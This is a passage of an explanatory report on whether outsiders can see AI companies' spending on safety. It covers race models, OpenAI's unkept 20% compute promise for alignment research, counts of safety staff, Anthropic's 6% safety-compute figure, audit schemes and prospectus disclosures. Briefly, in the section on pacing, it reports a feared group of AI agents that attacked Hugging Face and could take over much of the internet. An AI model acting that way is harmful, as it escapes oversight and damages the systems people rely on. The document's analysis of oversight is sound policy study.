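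In this case outsiders did attribute what they learned to safety, and the people who spoke to the newspaper considered it serious. Yet 17 months later more people wanted to subscribe than OpenAI could serve, so any damage to its reputation had not left it short of customers for long.

Companies across the industry are under pressure to move quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage to those that put speed first.

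### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this pressure into a mathematical model, which they published as a journal article in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Every value is equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
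3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

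Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the calculation is short. Suppose that every team has chosen the safety level *s*, and one team considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an additional risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

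*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take more risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team.

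Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2.

| What the teams know | A's safety | B's safety | A's score | B's score | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 (A just ahead) | 70% |

A wins every time, but it takes fewer precautions as the teams learn more. In the last row, B gains nothing if A succeeds, so B would give up all its precautions to win. That would bring B's score to 1.2, so A has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to win. With no information, neither team knows whether cutting safety would change the result, so either might cut it in a race it would have won anyway.

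Public information can also reduce the risk. If B's capability were 0.3, A's lead would be 1.2 and A could take every precaution. If A knew only its own capability, it would still choose a safety level of 0.75 and run a 25% risk, because it could not be sure B was so weak. But with these settings, three-quarters of all pairs are close enough for the leader to cut safety when capabilities are public. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is 0% when the teams know nothing, 33% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public.

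The formulas give quite different results for other settings:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams. When capability matters much less than cutting corners, as in the third row, public information is less dangerous than private information. With five teams, the risk is high regardless of what they know.

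*AI race*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that teams who believe the finding that ignorance is safest may become secretive, making it harder for them to trust each other.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has a more basic limitation as evidence about the visibility of safety costs. It varies whether teams can see each other's capability, but no team ever observes another team's safety level. Real AI companies can look up each other's benchmark scores but can't see how much safety work a rival did, such as whether it tested for six months or six days. A result about publishing capability doesn't show whether publishing testing times would be dangerous.

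### What happens when rivals can see restraint

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, made the model more realistic by adding luck. The team with the higher score doesn't always win:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × (A's score − B's score)))

*m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If A is 0.3 ahead, it wins 57% of the time at *m* = 1, 86% at *m* = 6 and almost always at *m* = 20. With high enmity, public information about capability is riskier than private information only when *m* is large, above about 6 in the paper's example. Below that, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close.

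Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, pushed the Americans to speed up their own programme by revealing that the Soviet one was further along than they had thought. But this model, too, varies only what states know about capability, not about safety effort.

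Other models come closer to making safety effort visible. In *To regulate or not* (2019), outsiders may catch a team that skips precautions at any step of the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains that nobody adopts the exposed team's product, so the team earns nothing in that round. Otherwise, teams share the market in proportion to their speed.

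A simplified calculation shows what exposure has to achieve. Suppose that a team without precautions works 1.5 times as fast as its careful rival. It takes 60% of the market, compared with 50% if both are careful. Leaving aside the money saved on precautions, cutting corners pays if

(1 − chance of exposure) × 60% > 50%

which is true when the chance of exposure is below about 17%. The result depends on exposure costing the team everything. If customers reacted mildly and it lost only a tenth of its earnings, it would keep 54% of the market's value and cutting corners would pay even if exposure were certain. OpenAI's experience after the Financial Times report looks more like the mild case. Making a safety cut visible won't deter a company if its customers carry on as before.

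*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance until each decides to stop for good, a decision that resembles a pause. The risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits depends on how far the more advanced one has gone. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger outweighs the profit from advancing. If each finds out late, a company that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival follows. When detection is slow enough, endless racing can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain.

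Faster detection does not always help. A company that only partly trusts its rival may prefer to see the other stop first, and quick detection means it loses little by waiting, but if both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection solves this problem because each company can count on an almost immediate response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies another danger near the end of a race, when a team that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own. It recommends combining verification with some way of sharing the prize.

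*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that rivals' behaviour matters. In the experiment, people's willingness to develop unsafely depended on their position in the race and on how earlier rounds had gone. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices after accounting for those factors. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they give little indication of how large the effect would be in a company.

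### Whether a rival could check a slowdown

Amodei proposed a way to make restraint visible in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since the summer. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

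1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside experts ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

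Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei called it the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compared it to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Some forms of the second step are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

The essay appeared on a Saturday, and by Monday other AI leaders had joined its call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh list Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among the supporters, along with more than 1,300 computer scientists who signed an open letter. They also cite critics who feared that government intervention would mainly protect the established companies. Karpf noted that the man proposing the slowdown ran the leading company, and asked whether the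 industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

It is easy to support a slowdown publicly if nobody can check what happens afterwards. At the World Economic Forum in January, Amodei said that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to reach. A rival could read a longer gap between another company's releases as a sign of caution, a failed training run, a chip shortage or fast progress on a model used only internally.

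Embedded evaluators could tell whether a training run had stopped, as OpenAI's did in September, and how long testers had worked on a model. A slowdown is harder to verify. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training, so evaluators can't just look for idle chips. They would have to compare the company's progress with the progress it would otherwise have made, which nobody can observe. A fixed limit on computing power or on the rate of improvement would be easier to check.

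The evaluators' findings must also reach competitors in a form they trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors between governments because governments are unlikely to give each other deep access. The same argument applies to companies with trade secrets. The technology for checking without such access is not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification in the near term would probably require letting inspectors read the developers' code.

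In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He called for legislation that would include evaluators and speed limits. He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily confirm this claim.

In the second essay, Amodei describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Safety work that customers never see can therefore help a developer hire people, but only if applicants know about it.

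Even good monitoring may work only for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. Each must be able to respond in time if the other secretly resumes. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating, which is true for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

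These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates for real countries. Growth in computing power would cause the same difficulty for two companies. Even if one could safely wait a year for proof that the other was cheating at the start of a pause, it would need that proof much sooner as the pause went on.

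## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research. This was unusual, because managers revise research budgets every few months and outsiders rarely hear about them. A pause in training is easier for outsiders to see because, unlike a research budget, it has a start and an end that a company can announce.

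### The promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The post also announced a new team, Superalignment, which had those four years to do this. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had distinguished the three alignment taxes, led the team.

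The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would first need a way to train models on tasks too hard for people to judge, and methods for finding faults in the resulting models. It would also test the whole process on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. Computing power was central to the plan, especially in the later years.

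OpenAI benefited from the promise before spending much on it. The post invited machine-learning researchers to apply for jobs, and Leike later told The New Yorker, in a passage thezvi quotes, that the new team was "a pretty effective retention tool". The magazine estimated that the promised computing power could be worth more than a billion dollars.

### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the company never kept the promise. Six unnamed people familiar with the alignment team told Kahn that its computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for additional "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.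 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

The team still produced research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Readers of that paper had no reason to suspect that the team was short of chips, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short from the start. If the five are right, the team may have suffered mainly because Sutskever, its most influential leader, had lost a power struggle. If the other source is right, OpenAI had never budgeted for its promise.

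Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. On May 17 Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was dissolving the team and moving them to other work.

Almost two years passed before anyone published a figure for the shortfall. In April 2026, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it got 1 to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. According to the magazine, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

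| What outsiders learned | First public evidence | Delay | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team was short of computing power | May 17, 2024 | 317 days after the promise | Leike's posts about his resignation |
| Its budget had never come close to 20% | May 21, 2024 | 321 days after the promise | Six unnamed sources |
| Its share was 1 to 2% | April 2026 | About two years and nine months after the promise | Four people who knew the team's work |
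| OpenAI had dissolved the team | By May 21, 2024 | A few days after the decision | Resignations and press reports |

The evidence for a large shortfall is good, though nobody has published the internal budgets. Leike complained under his own name, and OpenAI could have refuted the other accounts by publishing a figure. However, former members of a team may exaggerate how badly their employer treated it, and some of Kahn's six sources may also be among the magazine's four.

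Only insiders could see the shortage, and they had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs, their shares, or both. OpenAI had made departing employees sign an agreement that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

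Once the shortfall was reported, outsiders easily connected it to safety because OpenAI itself had named the purpose and the percentage. Without the promise, a report that one research team had received less computing power than it wanted would hardly have been news. A developer that avoids such promises therefore runs less risk of a scandal, even if it spends no more on safety.

### The dispute over what OpenAI had promised

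In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honor the promise and what steps it was taking to do so (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

NDTV (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the letter by saying the company would continue to uphold its promise, so he did not have to say how much computing power safety research was receiving. Altman then wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing power to "safety efforts across the entire company".

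The original post partly supports Altman. It called Superalignment the company's "chief basic research bet" but said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so computing power used by another team could count towards the 20%. But the post tied the promise to the problem of controlling superintelligence, and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate. Altman's wording covers both, so OpenAI could count the computing power it uses to stop ChatGPT from giving offensive answers, which the original promise seems to exclude.

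The timetable was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to read the percentage, and mentioned several possibilities. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% in equal parts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20%, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

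If the team received 1 or 2 units in the first year, it got at most a tenth of what the first reading required and less than half of what the second required. But 2 units would have been enough under the third. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its promise on that reading.

There is a reasonable technical case for using most of the computing power late. The team's plan called for vast amounts only after it had built an automated researcher, and 25 people might have struggled to make good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips in their first year. But this case doesn't explain why managers turned down requests for capacity that the team was ready to use. It is also hard to reconcile with Murati's reported remark that the commitment was unrealistic, since a company that intended to provide the computing power later would have had no need to say that.

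### What a check would have required

No amount of testing ChatGPT would have revealed the shortfall, because Superalignment was working on systems that did not exist yet. Outsiders could have checked the promise only if OpenAI had supplied several facts:

- the baseline, meaning how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and whether that included chips it had ordered but not received;
- the unit, which could be chips, hours of use, money or calculations;
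- the schedule for each of the four years;
- the kinds of work that counted;
- a date by which it would report the result.

The post gave only two of these, the overall period and the description of the problem. The choice of unit alone can change the answer considerably. For example, if a team gets 2% of a company's chips and each is a third as fast as the others, the team has only about 0.7% of the computing power.

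A pledge based on a fixed baseline also covers a smaller share of a company's computing power as the company grows. If OpenAI had four times as much computing power in 2025 as it had secured by July 2023, the promised 20% would be only 5% of the new total. Kwon's letter kept the baseline by referring to the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured". The senators' letter and Altman's post left it out, and a reader of either could easily have expected a safety budget that grew with the company.

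### Counting safety staff

Outsiders can track staff more easily than computing power, because researchers publish papers and often announce when they leave. But the first public total for departures from OpenAI came from a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on AI governance until April 2024. That August, he said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) and that about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up" over the course of the year. Outsiders could see each resignation when it happened, but they took up to eight months to learn that nearly half the group had left.

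Kokotajlo left before many of his colleagues, so he relied partly on what others told him. He acknowledged that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach, but did not address the numbers.

Outside estimates of safety staffing vary widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has 604 full-time-equivalent technical safety researchers, including 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Such estimates rest largely on companies' research agendas and publications. In March 2026 the columnist Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column. The summary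 gives roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI.

The figures for OpenAI, 15 and 200, are too far apart for a year of hiring to explain. The 15 is close to Kokotajlo's 16, probably because both mainly count people researching future, more powerful systems. The 200 may include people who test current models, handle misuse or write policy, but Olson's criteria are unclear. A developer could honestly quote either kind of figure, and a critic could quote the other.

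Each way of counting safety staff misses different people. Author lists leave out staff whose work never becomes a paper, and include outsiders who helped with one project. Job titles often don't help, because many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are called "members of technical staff". Professional profiles give more detail about what someone does, but people write them voluntarily and may not update them for years. None of these methods shows whether a person spends all week or one afternoon on safety.

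A safety team can also shrink relative to the company without anyone leaving. Mentat notes that OpenAI reportedly planned in March 2026 to nearly double its workforce within the year. If about 200 people worked on safety and that number stayed the same, their share would fall by almost half, with no resignations to alert the public. Job listings suggest that hiring was shifting toward sales. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's open positions, and from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's. Neither company was necessarily hiring fewer safety researchers, since the number of safety vacancies can rise while their share falls.

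### Closed and merged teams

After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. By April 2026 it had closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew, a business newsletter that summarized the New Yorker investigation. When New Yorker reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing".

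Closing a safety team does not necessarily reduce a company's safety work. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would focus on rigorously testing models in development and that they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may get earlier access to it and have more influence on its design. A separate team can become isolated, as Superalignment arguably did.

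But a team with its own name and leader has someone who can argue for its budget. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to win that argument, and the team did badly without him. A separate team is also easier for outsiders to follow. They noticed within days that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment, but they might not have noticed if the company had quietly moved ten of the team's 25 members to product work and kept the name. Once a safety team is merged into others, even former employees may struggle to say how much safety work continues.

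Altman's comments give some support to the view that priorities had changed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he explains the departures by saying his "vibes" don't fit much of traditional AI safety. He told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". This was before the security incidents of summer 2026, after which the company said it had shifted resources to safety.

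Public resignations are a less reliable sign. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026, warning of risks. A resignation can reveal a cut, as Leike's did, but people also leave because they disagree with a company's direction or want to do something else.

### Why measured work crowds out unmeasured work

A company can neglect safety research even if its managers sincerely believe in it. The economic model of employment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how. In the model, workers divide their effort between tasks, but their employer can measure only some of the results. One example is teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking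 and good writing.

In the simplest version, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a task that the employer can measure and *t*₂ into one that it can't. The worker receives a fixed wage *β* plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of measured effort. Effort has a personal cost *C*, which depends only on the total. On average, and leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the worker's gain is

*β* + *α* × *t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

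Moving one unit of effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one makes the work no harder and raises pay by *α*, so a worker offered any bonus puts nothing into the unmeasured task. With no bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. They prove that a fixed wage is better than any bonus if the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

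In an AI company, the managers are like the worker, and customers and investors pay the bonus. Suppose the managers have 100 units of computing power to divide between the product and safety research. If customers and investors reward only the product, and the managers care only about that reward, they will put all 100 units into the product.

Real managers may also care about safety for its own sake, and the hundredth unit spent on a product usually adds less than the first. A small change to the model allows for both. Let *p* be the units spent on the product and *s* the units spent on safety, and suppose the managers want to maximize

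*a* × √*p* + *b* × √*s*, where *p* + *s* = 100

Here *a* is the strength of the reward for the product and *b* is how much the managers value safety, plus any reward that outsiders give for it. The best division has *p*/*s* = *a*²/*b*², so safety receives

*s* = 100 × *b*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

| Reward for the product (*a*) | Weight on safety (*b*) | Units for the product | Units for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
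| 2 | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 7 | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 80 | 20 |

The managers care about safety to the same degree in each of the first three rows. Their safety budget falls from 20 units to 2 only because the product has become more rewarding, as it might when demand takes off or a rival catches up. In the last row, outsiders can see the safety budget and reward it strongly enough to restore the original split. The numbers are invented and are not evidence that this happened at OpenAI.

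Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies apply only partly to AI companies. An employer can reduce the bonus for measured work, but nobody can make customers stop preferring better products. An employer can also restrict how workers spend their time, and a fixed minimum for safety research would work similarly. OpenAI's 20% promise resembled such a minimum, but it didn't restrict the company because no outsider could enforce it.

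The paper also recommends putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. This supports keeping safety researchers on a separate team, since on a product team they would all feel pressure to work on the next launch. Superalignment was already separate, but it still got too little computing power because the managers who allocated it also had products to support. Separation would probably have helped more if the team had controlled its own chips.

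The conflict weakens when one kind of work makes the other easier. In the model, rewarding the measured task can then increase effort on both. Goldman points out that some of the best methods for controlling today's models came from researchers concerned with AGI safety, and companies have a commercial reason to fund research that improves their products. Research on systems that may not exist for years does less to improve the next product, so managers under pressure are more likely to cut it.

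### Anthropic's figure for safety compute

Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer that has published the share of its computing power used for safety. It published the figure on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12%. No leading developer seems to publish the share of its staff who work on safety.

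Anthropic's 6% figure is more informative than OpenAI's promise because it describes what a company did in a particular week. But Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety work, and one week may not be typical of a year. The figure also isn't comparable to the 1 to 2% for Superalignment, because it covers all safety work as a share of research computing power, while the Superalignment figure covers a single team as a share of total computing power.

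Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of a disclosure that shows how much these choices matter. Their company uses its computing power as follows:

| Use | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
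| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the other research is safety research, this company could truthfully say that it devotes 4% of its total computing power, or 6% of its research computing power, to safety research. If it wanted to look careful, it would instead cite the 8% of the total that goes to safety research and safeguards together.

Their proposal for checking such figures has four steps:

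1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, the time used, the person responsible and the code or data involved.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, partly with AI and partly by hand. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, known errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
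4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample is an easy way to discourage false labels. If projects are selected with probability proportional to the computing power they use, and 5% of the computing power labelled as safety research goes to capability research, a sample of 30 has about a 79% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share is 20%, the sample will almost certainly include one. Catching it depends on honest descriptions and on the reader recognizing that the project is mislabelled, which is often difficult because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability research.

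Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a determined cheat could defeat the basic procedure by mislabeling work or running it on chips outside the logged system. With additional safeguards, they think the error could stay at around 6%. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose, verifying a slowdown in which capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. But if the error is a share of all computing power, it is larger than the 4% that their example company uses for other research. Auditors may therefore be able to confirm a large change in how a company uses its chips long before they can confirm that it devotes a small share of them to safety.

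Anthropic called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It planned to give the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed similar access to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they could monitor these measurements. Evaluators could compare the reported 6% with the underlying logs and repeat the calculation for weeks that Anthropic had not chosen.

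An assessment from November 2026 suggests how much the public might learn from this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see, and METR said much of that material was open to several interpretations.

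Anthropic would have less reason to redact the share of its computing power spent on safety research than to redact details of its research methods. Those details can help a competitor, but a single percentage, confirmed by an evaluator and published every quarter, would reveal very little. It would also let outsiders notice within months if the company cut its safety research.

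## Anthropic's share prospectus: what investors are told

Less than six weeks after publishing the 6% figure, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public share sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that the prospectus covers revenue, customers and ownership in detail and lists 18 summary risks. Investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits something important, so a company has more reason to be careful in one than in a blog post.

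### Safety research in the accounts

Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives the three largest categories, and subtracting them from the total gives the rest.

| Expense, January to June 2026 | $ billion | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 8.95 | 53% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 | 19% |
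| Personnel | 3.15 | 19% |
| Everything else | 1.71 | 10% |

These categories mostly group spending by what Anthropic bought rather than what the spending was for. None of the three named categories is safety research, or research and development as a whole. The cost of a chip that runs a safety experiment falls under computing, and a safety researcher's salary falls under personnel. Even if the remaining $1.71 billion included a line for safety, that line would leave out most of the cost of safety work.

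An investor could still estimate a rough ceiling for spending on safety compute by assuming that all of the computing expense went on research and that safety took 6% of it, as it did in the week in July for which Anthropic published a figure. Safety compute would then have cost about $540 million in the half-year, or 3% of operating expenses. The true figure was probably well below that, because much of the computing power served customers. If half of the expense went on research, the estimate falls to $270 million. Investors can't get much closer, because Anthropic can divide its computing power differently every week.

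The accounts are even less useful for spotting a cut to safety research. If Anthropic moved half of its safety researchers' chips to serving customers, it would pay the same for the chips and earn more from them, so investors would see only better quarterly results.

Anthropic had a particular reason to want more chips for customers in the third quarter, because it was renting extra computing power at high prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compares the results to the end of September, which Anthropic filed in an amendment on November 2, with those of the previous quarter. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of computing power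 rented at short notice, which cost far more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A company in that position can avoid renting a chip at the higher price for each one it moves from safety research to serving customers. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but its investors would have struggled to tell if it had.

### What a delay would cost

Investors can estimate the cost of a delay much more easily. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that delaying or limiting its models could slow its gains in capability relative to its rivals. It also discloses that recent model versions brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Investors who read these disclosures together can see that holding back a model for safety reasons could cause the company to fall behind its rivals, and that most of its income depends on new models.

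Eighty per cent of third-quarter revenue is just over $1 billion a week. An investor could use that for a rough estimate:

revenue lost = weekly revenue from recent models × weeks of delay × share of that revenue lost

| Share of revenue lost during the delay | 4-week delay | 12-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 10% | $0.4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 25% | $1.0 billion | $3.1 billion |

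The percentages in the left column are guesses. But even at 5%, a 12-week delay would cost more than the company's operating loss for the quarter, before subtracting any savings on computing power.

The 80% is not the revenue at risk from a delay, because existing models stay on sale and Anthropic loses only the customers who leave and the growth the new model would have brought. The percentage also partly reflects how quickly Anthropic's customers move to its new models. If most of them would have paid for the older version anyway, a late release costs much less than the figure suggests.

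The amendment made the risk of a delay look more immediate. Anthropic added that "we may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that sets out which safeguards it needs as its models improve. The threshold concerns AI dramatically speeding up progress, and Rijo explains that reaching it would trigger additional safety rules. Investors were not told how many weeks those rules would take or how much they would cost.

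Anthropic also gave investors some reassurance that it would not slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. He also found that Anthropic's central business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. An investor who accepts that account should expect short delays for particular models rather than a long voluntary slowdown.

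### Customers lost to safety rules

The filing also quantifies or at least describes a few other safety costs. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who had broken its usage policy or terms. Revenue for that period was $33.2 billion, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

That range gives investors an idea of what strict enforcement might cost. It probably overstates the safety cost, because people can break Anthropic's terms in ways that have little to do with safety, and some would comply if warned. But it is considerably higher than the ceiling for safety compute, even after adjusting for the longer period. It also gives investors a reason to prefer lenient enforcement, at least until one of those customers causes serious harm.

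Outside testing carries a financial risk too. Franzen reports that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside model evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties. Investors can see that this safety measure might become expensive, but they can't estimate the cost.

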